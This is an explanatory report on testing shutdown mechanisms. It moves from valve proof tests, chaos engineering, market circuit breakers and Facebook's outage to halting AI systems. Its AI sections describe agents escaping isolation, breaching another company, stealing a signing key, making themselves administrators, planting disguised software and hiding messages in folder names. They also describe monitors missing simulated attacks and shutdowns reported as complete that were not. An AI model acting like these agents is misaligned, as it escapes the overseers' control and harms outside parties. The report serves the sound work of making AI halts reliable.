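Test results also help check the failure rate used to choose the interval. With regular, complete tests, the share of tests that find a dangerous failure is about λτ, or twice the PFD from hidden failures. If 1.6 per cent of yearly valve tests find a failure, the PFD is about 0.008. Norway's offshore safety regulator collects such results from operators, who report how many shutdown valves, gas detectors and other barriers they tested each year and how many failed.

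Even a large set of records leaves considerable uncertainty. Kriescher's records of 130 pipeline valves gave a failure rate of 0.023 a year. If the failures were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.015 to 0.033, which includes the example valve's rate of 0.016.

Suppose a plant has 40 valves like the one in the example and tests each of them once a year. It should expect 40 × 0.016, or 0.64, failures a year. The Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare, independent events, gives these probabilities:

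| Failures found in one year | If the rate is 0.016 | If the rate is three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 15% |
| One | 34% | 28% |
| Two | 11% | 27% |
| Three or more | 3% | 30% |

Three failures in one year would be surprising enough to justify an investigation, but they would not prove that the failure rate has risen. Among 20 such groups of valves, at least one would have three or more failures in about 42 per cent of years, even if every valve performed as expected. A real rise could also be missed, because a group whose failure rate had tripled would still have fewer than three failures in 70 per cent of years.

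The investigation should start by checking whether the failures share a cause. If all three valves had solenoids from the same batch, the plant should replace every solenoid from that batch, including those in valves that passed. If the faults came from three unrelated kinds of wear, a higher failure rate is more plausible and a shorter interval makes sense. If the rate doubles, the plant has to halve the interval to keep the PFD from hidden failures constant. The interval that balances hidden failures against bypass time falls by only about 30 per cent, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate.

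A plant needs much more evidence to lengthen an interval than to shorten it. Five years without a failure among the 40 valves would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.015 a year, which is hardly better than the original assumption. To justify doubling the interval at the same PFD, the plant would have to show that the rate is below 0.008, which would take more than nine years without a failure. Green and Bell recommend a statistical method when there are fewer than ten failures, and say plants should generally change the failure rate in their calculations only if the observed rate is worse than the assumed one.

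Results from passed tests can show that equipment is deteriorating before it fails a test. Green and Bell advise reviewers to look for trip points that drift from one test to the next and for slowing responses. If the example valve had to close within ten seconds and took six, seven and then eight and a half seconds in three successive yearly tests, it would have passed each time, but the plant should overhaul it before the next test.

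## How software companies and stock exchanges rehearse a stop

A valve usually deteriorates slowly, so last year's test result is still useful evidence. But engineers keep changing software, and any change can break a safeguard that worked the day before. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), a paper on practice at the streaming company Netflix, warns that confidence in old test results falls as the system changes. Large internet companies therefore test some safeguards every working day, often on systems that customers are using. Stock exchanges can't test a halt of the whole US market during live trading, so they rehearse it on Saturdays.

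### Breaking a small part of a running service

Netflix runs on many small services, one of which records where each viewer stopped watching. If that service fails, viewers should still be able to watch, even though they lose their place. Engineers write substitute behaviour like this, called a fallback, for many services. A fallback runs only when something breaks, so a fault in it can stay hidden, just as a fault in a shutdown valve can. To find such faults, engineers cause the failure on purpose, a practice called fault injection.

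*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix rehearses the failure of a service. The engineer first states the expected result, here that people can still start videos when the bookmark service fails. The platform then picks 1 per cent of users at random for the experiment and another 1 per cent as a control group. Each group gets its own small copy of the servers that call the bookmark service. Requests from the experimental group carry a label that makes those calls return an error, while the bookmark service keeps working for everyone else.

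During the experiment, the platform counts how many videos start successfully in each group. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data can be five minutes old, which is too stale for an abort rule, so a separate program updates the count every second. If the experimental group does much worse than the control group, the platform stops the experiment. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work and can respond, and together they may affect at most 5 per cent of the traffic in any region.

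The abort threshold is hard to set. A single device that keeps retrying can inflate its group's error count, so the engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially. The count of successful starts is less noisy but hides problems that affect few people. Suppose one brand of television accounts for one start in a thousand and stops working. If starts are independent, chance makes the counts in two groups of about N starts each differ by roughly √(2N). The lost starts would amount to twice that difference only after about 8 million starts in each group. A fault that blocked one start in ten would reach that level after about 800.

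The experiments revealed several waiting times that engineers had set wrongly, and some services that were more important than their owners had intended. In one case, the platform added a delay of about 900 milliseconds to certain calls. The delayed calls occupied every available thread (a slot in which a program handles a call), so the software rejected new calls. With Netflix's default of ten threads, a program can complete only about 11 such calls a second. The fix was to give up on slow calls sooner.

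A system could pass an experiment and still be vulnerable to failures that the experiment did not cover. In one Netflix experiment, the rest of the system coped when a service returned errors. Netflix later had an incident in which all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them. The automated platform also skips experiments that it classes as unsafe, for example because a service has no fallback. This protects customers but leaves the skipped services untested.

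Practitioners disagree about whether to experiment on live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice, reports that some recommend isolated copies to protect users, while others argue that copies behave too differently from the real system. The review favours live experiments where engineers can control the fault. But an experiment on 1 per cent of users, like a partial-stroke test, can miss problems that appear only at full scale. Netflix therefore tests at several scales. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down individual servers throughout the working week, and a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire region.

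### Google's simulated earthquake

Google began its disaster recovery tests in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider account in Communications of the ACM, describes how the annual exercise grew. At first, teams ran only safe tests of their own services. Later, the organisers shut down the main servers that managed Google's source code, which exposed several critical functions that had no backup elsewhere. After teams fixed those, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the campus.

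Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their own workstations, but these workstations were on the disconnected campus. The outage also disrupted the systems that check passwords, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency calls, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that was down. Another system, which tracked approvals for internal business, moved successfully to a new location but was useless because everyone who could approve a request or appoint a substitute was at headquarters.

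The exercises also tested written plans. In the first one, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line held only 40 callers. Staff at a data centre running on backup generators needed to buy diesel without their usual approvers but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

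Before each exercise, experts from several departments review every test, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. A command centre watches all the tests and can reverse one that goes wrong. Services that would certainly fail can skip a test, but Google counts them as having failed. Even with these precautions, the exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue.

### The market's circuit breakers

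In 1988, US stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply. They did so after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in one day in October 1987. The system now compares the S&P 500 index, which tracks 500 large companies, with its close on the previous day.

| Level | Fall in the index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 p.m. |
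| 2 | 13% | As for Level 1 |
| 3 | 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The original trip points were fixed numbers of index points, so they became more sensitive as share prices rose. A 250-point fall was 12 per cent in 1988 but only about 4.5 per cent in 1996. The exchanges raised the lower limit to 350 points in early 1997, but on 27 October that year, a fall of 4.5 per cent triggered the first halt. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, prices fell further, and a second halt closed the market for the day at a loss of about 7 per cent. The exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, concluded that neither fall had justified a halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, starting at 10 per cent. That was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices fell 9 per cent within minutes and rebounded. The exchanges adopted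 the present levels in 2012.

No halts occurred for more than 22 years after October 1997. Then, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, there were Level 1 halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened.

A group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed these events in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The halt depends on a chain of messages. The index provider sends a new value every second to a data processor, which calculates how far the index has fallen and announces when the fall passes a limit. Each listing exchange then sends halt messages for its shares, which the processor passes on to other exchanges and trading firms. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges send resume messages and hold auctions to set new opening prices.

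In the four halts of March 2020, all of the more than 9,000 shares and similar securities stopped trading on time. The options exchanges had to halt about 900,000 contract series and were slower. They cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. CME, the futures exchange in Chicago, did not receive the processor's messages. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading manually, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

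The Working Group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) that the mechanism had worked and had done no apparent harm, but it called the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare, and prices normally become steadier as the morning goes on. A trading halt can work as designed and still not calm the market, whereas a shutdown valve that closes on time normally removes the hazard.

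### What a Saturday test covers

The data processors test the circuit breakers across the industry four times a year. OPRA (2025), which distributes options prices, lists four Saturday tests for 2026, and only the 12 September test includes Level 3. The April test ran from 8:30 a.m. to noon, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism*.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) must take part in every industry-wide test. The firms it designates under SEC rules for critical market systems must join at least one a year, and other members may join. NYSE's original proposal did not require the exchange to take part or anyone to keep reviewing the design. The SEC opened proceedings over both omissions before approving a revised version in 2022.

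After the test, a firm must attest that it can receive and process the halt messages, resume messages and market data, and that it can send orders as it normally would after a halt. The rule also accepts an attestation that the firm has attempted to do so. An attempt is weak evidence of success, but the firm must report any messages it could not process, and Nasdaq's form (2026) has a space for them.

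The next table compares a Saturday test with the live halts of 2020.

| Link | Saturday test | Live halt |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the fall | Simulated fall | Index calculated from live prices |
| Delivering halt and resume messages | Tested for the firms that take part | Used by the whole market |
| Stopping trades during a rush of orders | Probably little real load | Fully exercised |
| Stopping futures by hand at CME | Not reached by the processor's messages | Fully exercised |
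| Setting prices when trading resumes | Test orders | Real buyers and sellers |

Some exchanges keep tests separate from real trading by using dummy shares. TXSE's *Updated Test Schedule* (2026) lists five for its opening and closing auctions on a test day in July. An auction in a dummy share shows that the software works, but not whether frightened investors will return. The delays on the options exchanges would also have been hard to notice on a quiet Saturday, when few orders arrive and a late halt produces few stray trades. Traders learned from the live halts. Members of the Working Group recalled that differences between the exchanges' rules caused some confusion at first, which eased after the first halt.

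Preparing for a test can also reveal faults. In 2019, while planning their first rehearsal of how they would reopen the day after a Level 3 halt, the exchanges discovered that they intended to reopen in different ways. They also found that one data processor would have rejected many official closing prices during such a halt. They corrected both problems in March 2020, about nine months after the rehearsal, but the corrections have never been tested in a real Level 3 halt.

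The reviews after March 2020 left the trigger levels and the 15-minute halt unchanged. CME now reopens its stock index futures five minutes before shares resume trading, so that investors have a price to go by. Nasdaq's options exchanges removed delays in their response to halt messages. The Working Group also identified the index as a single point of failure. The provider calculates it in three data centres, but no independent organisation maintained a backup, so the provider said it would arrange one. Since 2022 the exchanges have had to report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review the system after any market fall of more than 5 per cent, even if trading continues.

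### When the recovery tools stop too

Facebook, now called Meta, had practised large shutdowns for years before its worst one. After Hurricane Sandy knocked out data centres on the US East Coast in 2012, the company began running "storm drills", in which it disconnects a whole data centre or region. Sverdlik (2016), in *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers*, reports that users noticed nothing during the first few drills, but engineers struggled to control the redirected traffic and found that restarting a data centre took much longer than shutting it down. They wrote a partly automated procedure for both and timed every step in each drill.

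On 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone instead. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. As with a forgotten bypass, nobody knew this protection was missing until they needed it.

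An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer requests for the internet addresses of its services. If a site can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising itself to the rest of the internet, because its own connection is probably faulty. This works well when one site loses contact, since the others take over. This time every site lost contact and stopped advertising itself at once, so nobody outside could find Facebook's servers.

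The same failure disabled the tools engineers needed to fix it. Many internal tools relied on the address system that had just gone down. Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down as well. The company sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even by hand. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's login system. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

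The storm drills helped with the restart. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and restoring everything at once could have overloaded the electrical systems. Engineers had practised bringing the load back gradually and did so without another major failure. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone. Each drill had left most of the network running, including the parts the engineers needed for their own work.

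A test on 1 per cent of users has the same limitation, because the login system, the alerts and the engineers' tools all keep working. A company could check whether recovery depends on such systems, without stopping the service, by asking a small team to carry out the recovery procedure on equipment that serves no customers, with no access to the company's network, login system or address system. Google did something similar on a larger scale in its earthquake exercise, when it disconnected its headquarters campus.

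An independent way in also gives attackers another target, and Facebook judged that tighter everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That tradeoff is easier to accept when the system has already stopped, because the delay only prolongs the outage. If the engineers had needed the same access to stop something harmful, such as a misbehaving AI system, the harm would have continued while they tried to get into the building.

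## What stopping an AI system involves, and what has been required and tried

A company that offers an AI model over the internet runs many copies of it at once. Each copy uses the same weights, the numbers that training produces, to answer requests, a process called inference. Switching off the company's servers stops inference. But many customers use models as agents, programs that let a model run commands, log in to other systems and pass tasks to other agents, sometimes for days. A script that an agent started can keep running after the model has stopped.

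The halt mechanism of an AI system includes the alerts, decisions, technical controls and confirmation that people use to stop the system. It resembles a plant's chain of sensor, logic unit and final element, such as a valve, except that people usually make the decision and several separate controls replace the valve. A partial halt stops a limited part of the service, such as one agent, one customer or one group of servers. A full halt stops every running copy that the operator controls.

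### From the alert to the restart

Suppose a customer's AI agent, while repairing a program, finds an old password and uses it to log in to another company's servers. To stop the agent, the operator first needs an alert. Monitoring software, often another AI model, reads the agent's commands and written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. It does the job of a pressure transmitter, but it doesn't measure a single quantity, so it has no obvious trip point.

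Someone then has to verify the alert, since the agent may have had permission to use the password. The agent keeps running during the check, so the check has to finish before serious harm occurs, just as a valve has to close within the process safety time. The time available can be very short. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

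Someone on duty must then have the authority to decide what to stop. Stopping one agent inconveniences one customer, but a full halt cuts off everyone, including customers who have built the model into essential services. An operator may therefore let only senior managers order a full halt, and they are harder to reach at night. The choice also depends on which users the operator can tell apart. If a government orders it to cut off a group whose members it can't identify, it can comply only by cutting off everyone.

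The first technical step is to stop inference, which the operator can do by refusing the agent's requests, closing its session or shutting down the servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The vendor claims that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim that a careful buyer would want to test.

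Stopping inference does not invalidate a password the AI system has stolen, and a script may still be using it. The operator has to revoke stolen credentials separately and disable anything that can issue new ones. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes how its agents took the key that an internal server used to sign administrators' access tokens. Agents running a different model later found the key among leftover files and used it to make themselves administrators again. Cancelling the old tokens would not have prevented this, because the key could sign new ones.

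The agent may also have queued or delegated work, such as a scheduled job or a task for another agent. One of OpenAI's agents placed its own software in an internal store under the name of a trusted package, and a test machine starting up later could have fetched and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. If a machine had fetched the software when it restarted after a halt, the agent's code would have run with no model involved.

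The operator then has to confirm that everything has stopped. A screen showing no requests to the model is good evidence only if it covers every copy. If staff use the same list of copies to stop the model and to check that it has stopped, they will neither stop a copy missing from the list nor notice that it is still running.

The last step is recovery, in which the operator finds out what went wrong and decides which work is safe to resume before restarting the model. A halt normally leaves the model's weights intact, so a restart is possible. The operator may need AI to investigate. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the monitoring model runs on the servers that a full halt switches off, the operator loses its alerts and much of its ability to investigate, just as Facebook's engineers lost their tools when their network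 went down.

### Copies the operator can't reach

A halt mechanism works only on machines and accounts that the operator controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware, as can anyone who steals weights that were never published. Taking the file off the developer's website only prevents new downloads from there. According to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, a Californian government report of November 2026 acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

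Agents can also leave material on other people's systems. OpenAI's agents stored credentials and attack code in an account at another company, and launched part of the attack from a container that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI could disconnect its agents from the account and the container, but it could not cancel Hugging Face's credentials. Hugging Face had replaced two of them before OpenAI contacted it.

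A customer's ordinary software can defeat a halt. Some programs switch automatically to another company's model when their usual one stops responding. This keeps a service running during an outage, but it could also let an agent continue a harmful task after the halt.

In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withdrawing the authorisation would stop any copy of a model running on those chips, whoever held the weights. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that the think tank thinks they need better protection against deliberate circumvention. It also reports that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Models could still run on existing chips without the feature.

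### OpenAI's stops as unplanned tests

OpenAI had to stop its own agents several times in the summer of 2026, and its technical report describes those stops in enough detail to treat them as tests. The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards off to measure what its models could do. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied software packages.

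| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced an alert to the evaluation and let it continue | Agents kept administrator access to the package server |
| 5 July | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 19–20 July | Stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut research workloads off from outside networks | Other work with the same family of models |
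| 23 July | Reported all workloads with that family shut down and locked away the weights | One checkpoint, or saved version of a model |
| 29 July | Shut down the checkpoint, which staff had since identified | None reported |

On 27 June, the alert and the verification both worked, and responders discovered that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. A better switch would have made no difference, because nobody tried to use one. In late May, another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people in charge of incident response in early July did not know how much this mattered.

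The stop on 5 July failed after the restart. OpenAI removed the credentials agents had been sharing, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages. But OpenAI had trained the model while the message board and internet connection were available, and rebuilding the server did not change the model. Within about a day of the restart, agents had built a new message board by writing notes into folder names, and they soon found another flaw that gave them internet access.

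The stop that began on 19 July was much broader, and it provides the best evidence on how long a shutdown takes and how reliably it can be confirmed. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation soon after investigating that day's alert. It took about four days to report that every workload with the model family had stopped, and ten days to shut down the last copy it knew of. The report of a complete stop was wrong for six of those days because it had missed a checkpoint. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as low-traffic, which suggests that it was still answering a few requests. OpenAI also says that all training and inference related to the main model ended on 25 July, two days after the first report. Models derived from the main model, which stopped at the same time, may explain the difference.

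In plant terms, the state on 23 July is the as-found result. Someone who recorded only the state on 29 July would have counted the stop as complete and missed the weakness in the confirmation. Conditions were also fairly favourable, because the models ran in OpenAI's own research environment and the company reports no effect on the availability of its products. The stop therefore provides little evidence of how quickly OpenAI could stop a model with millions of users.

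OpenAI also made planned pauses, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two. Immediately after the incident, the company paused inference with its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited way of running code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Separately, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release.

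The announcement, dated 18 August, gives the scope of both pauses but not how long they took to implement or how anyone confirmed them. Managers can choose when to begin a two-week pause for engineering work and let staff finish what they are doing, so the pause shows that the company is willing to stop training but not whether it could do so during an attack. The gradual restart is more informative because OpenAI required each workload to meet new security conditions, a requirement it had not imposed when it resumed evaluations on 7 July.

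The US government suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The suspension could count as a test of cutting off access if somebody recorded who lost it, how long that took and whether any route to the models stayed open. Because the stop was imposed from outside, it would not test the developer's own alerts or its willingness to act on them. The suspension also illustrates the harm that stopping a widely used product can do. In a letter, the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) warns that unpredictable interruptions could discourage customers from building US models into critical work. It adds that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, although one share price is weak evidence of lost customers.

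The same letter mentions a problem with recovery. The company that OpenAI's model had breached used a Chinese model to investigate, because leading US models' refusals made them hard to use for forensic work. A company that needs AI to investigate an incident should know beforehand which model it will use and whether that model would still be available after a halt.

### What developers say they have

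OpenAI's procedure now begins with automated monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

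Together, the two steps can take an hour, not counting the time before detection or the time needed for the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the inference it covers. The company requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, can use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the monitoring covers all inference with tools.

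On 27 June, responders understood the activity and judged it acceptable. The new rule would have required them to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because it was accurate. The rule would have helped only if the monitoring had given the alert the highest priority.

OpenAI's procedure is to stop the activity when in doubt, the same principle as a valve that closes when its cable breaks. Unlike the valve, though, the procedure requires someone to act, so the agents continue if nobody answers the page. To follow the principle fully, the procedure would have to pause the activity after 30 minutes unless someone had marked the alert as false.

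Paging three teams makes a missed alert less likely only if any one of them can order the pause. Suppose each team has a 1 in 10 chance of not responding in time. If one team can act alone, the pause fails only when all three fail to respond in time, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. If all three must agree, the pause fails when any team doesn't respond in time, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Both figures assume that the teams fail independently, which would not be true if the paging system broke down. It is unclear from OpenAI's public description which arrangement applies, but the company says its incident plan will include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

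OpenAI's eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would not have to wait for people, but a false alarm could then stop the system, so OpenAI would have to accept more false shutdowns or set a higher threshold for triggering them. It repeated the aim in a letter to members of Congress on 31 August. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that OpenAI also promised closer monitoring in the letter and described tighter limits on internet access during safety tests.

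Greg Casar, one of the Democrats who had asked for the information, found the answer insufficient and objected that OpenAI had not released its logs (Casar, 2026). He also asked again about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which he said no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied. If the reports are correct, those disconnections were bypasses, and it matters whether anybody authorised them, set a time limit or checked afterwards that monitoring was working again.

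OpenAI has checked its monitoring against the July incident and says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company also says it used what it learned from the investigation to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, so they should be expected to catch that incident. The result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an attack that unfolds differently.

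Anthropic has published more about whether its monitoring detects problems than about what happens afterward. When the monitoring flags something, Anthropic can delay a risky action and alert a person. Axios reports that 40 simulated attacks designed to test this monitoring were each run through it ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time, caught only 8 every time, and caught the other 12 some of the time.

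Anthropic's overall figure of 50 per cent apparently counts an attack as caught if the monitoring flagged it at least once in ten trials, but the monitoring may get only one chance to catch a real attack. On these figures, the probability of catching a randomly chosen attack in a single trial is between 23 and 47 per cent. The designers made these attacks hard to spot, so the monitoring may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But if real demands resembled these attacks, the alert would fail more than half the time, however good the rest of the halt mechanism was. For comparison, a plant's shutdown function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail on at most one demand in ten.

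Anthropic's incidents also suggest that detection is the weaker part. In a second letter, Casar notes that, by Anthropic's account, the first of three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Casar had also asked when staff must report an incident to the company's leadership, those affected and the government, and he considered the answer incomplete.

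### Whether the law would require a test

US offshore rules require operators to have safety valves on their wells and to test them every month. Lawmakers working on AI have focused on the ability to stop a system and on who may order a stop, and less on whether anyone must check beforehand that the stop works.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917 and was still in committee at the start of September. The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

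These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill doesn't require them to test that ability periodically. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security would publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. The standards could recommend tests, but companies could ignore them. The Secretary might argue that a company can't maintain an ability it never checks, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

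Verification comes only after a serious incident. If the Secretary then orders a stop, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must check this confirmation through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. Such an independent check might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI missed on 23 July. But the company must act only "as soon as practicable", so there is no fixed deadline to measure the stop against.

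The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a company could run a drill, watch the system interfere with the shutdown and not have to report it as an incident. This makes testing less risky for the company but deprives the regulator of some of the most useful results.

The other clause gives a company 30 days after discovering a technical defect to correct it without committing a violation. Suppose a software change breaks the stop the day after a yearly test, and the company discovers the fault at the next test and repairs it 30 days later. The stop would have been broken for almost 13 months without a violation. Without the yearly test, the fault could last until an emergency revealed it, and the 30 days would begin only then. Fines of up to $2 million a day give a company a reason to repair faults it knows about but little reason to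 look for others.

The European Union already has some of the powers that the American bill would create. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. Taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop it, because copies could keep running elsewhere or inside the company. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the July incident was internal and never on the market, so it's unclear whether even the act's duty to report serious incidents applied.

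Article 14 of the same act comes closer to requiring an emergency stop like a plant's. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps run critical infrastructure or select job applicants. Once the duties apply, developers will have to design these systems so that a person can use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop could itself cause harm if the software controls a physical process. Article 14 sets no interval for testing the stop procedure.

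California's proposals go further. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations on AI safety, which the governor's office summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state's politics, reports that developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down.

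A single successful demonstration would satisfy that wording, but it would be weak evidence that the same system could still be shut down a year and many software changes later. Al Bayan describes a stricter requirement. Independent technical bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures and check that advanced models can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. Companies would have to prepare these procedures with their cloud providers, and the procedures would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Involving the providers makes sense because a developer that rents its servers may not have final control over shutting them down.

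UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a shutdown order would take effect at once, even if the company challenged it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, so companies would need partial halts that work as well as a full one. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance, so every real stop would also serve as a test if the investigators received the records they needed.

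None of this is binding yet. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants to make shutdown authority law. Three members of Congress released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the bill would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The commentary points out that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would justify an order.

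## Planning a test of an AI shutdown mechanism

In the second half of 2026, several people published proposals for testing whether an AI system stops when someone orders it to. Most are short opinion articles, and the main official text is interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The proposals mainly cover what an operator should check after the stop order. They cover much less about which tests to run, how to handle muted alerts or when to repeat a test, so an operator has to adapt those parts of the plan from industrial practice.

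### Pass criteria

The plan starts by defining what counts as a pass. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a broadband provider's support agent that at first only checks outages and prepares repair tickets. Once the agent receives credentials to change network settings, notify contractors and update customers' accounts, the provider needs to know that it can stop the agent.

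The agent has to stop in time. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems in Eurasia Review, proposes that people must be able to interrupt unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. This limit is much like a plant's process safety time. If a bad network setting could cut off emergency calls within ten minutes, detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent must together take less than ten minutes. The test should time each step separately.

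A shutdown drill should keep timing until the last action by anything the agent started, including scripts and queued jobs. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. This system would have done well in a drill that timed only the alert and the response.

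The agent must also leave nothing behind that can still act. To check this, an authorised employee in Tsipursky's drill asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a vendor notification and an account update that are both queued. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened. The agent's credentials should expire at a set time, but the drill has to revoke them before then, because the expiry could otherwise hide a failed revocation.

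If the agent can schedule a job for 2 a.m., a clean result at 5 p.m. doesn't show whether the shutdown stopped that job. The checker should keep watching for longer than the longest delay the system allows, or the drill should include decoys with short delays that use the same scheduler.

Some actions can't be recalled. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction that an agent has already sent to another system when it stops. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or can still be stopped. A realistic pass criterion for such actions is that staff can account for all of them and correct the harmful ones.

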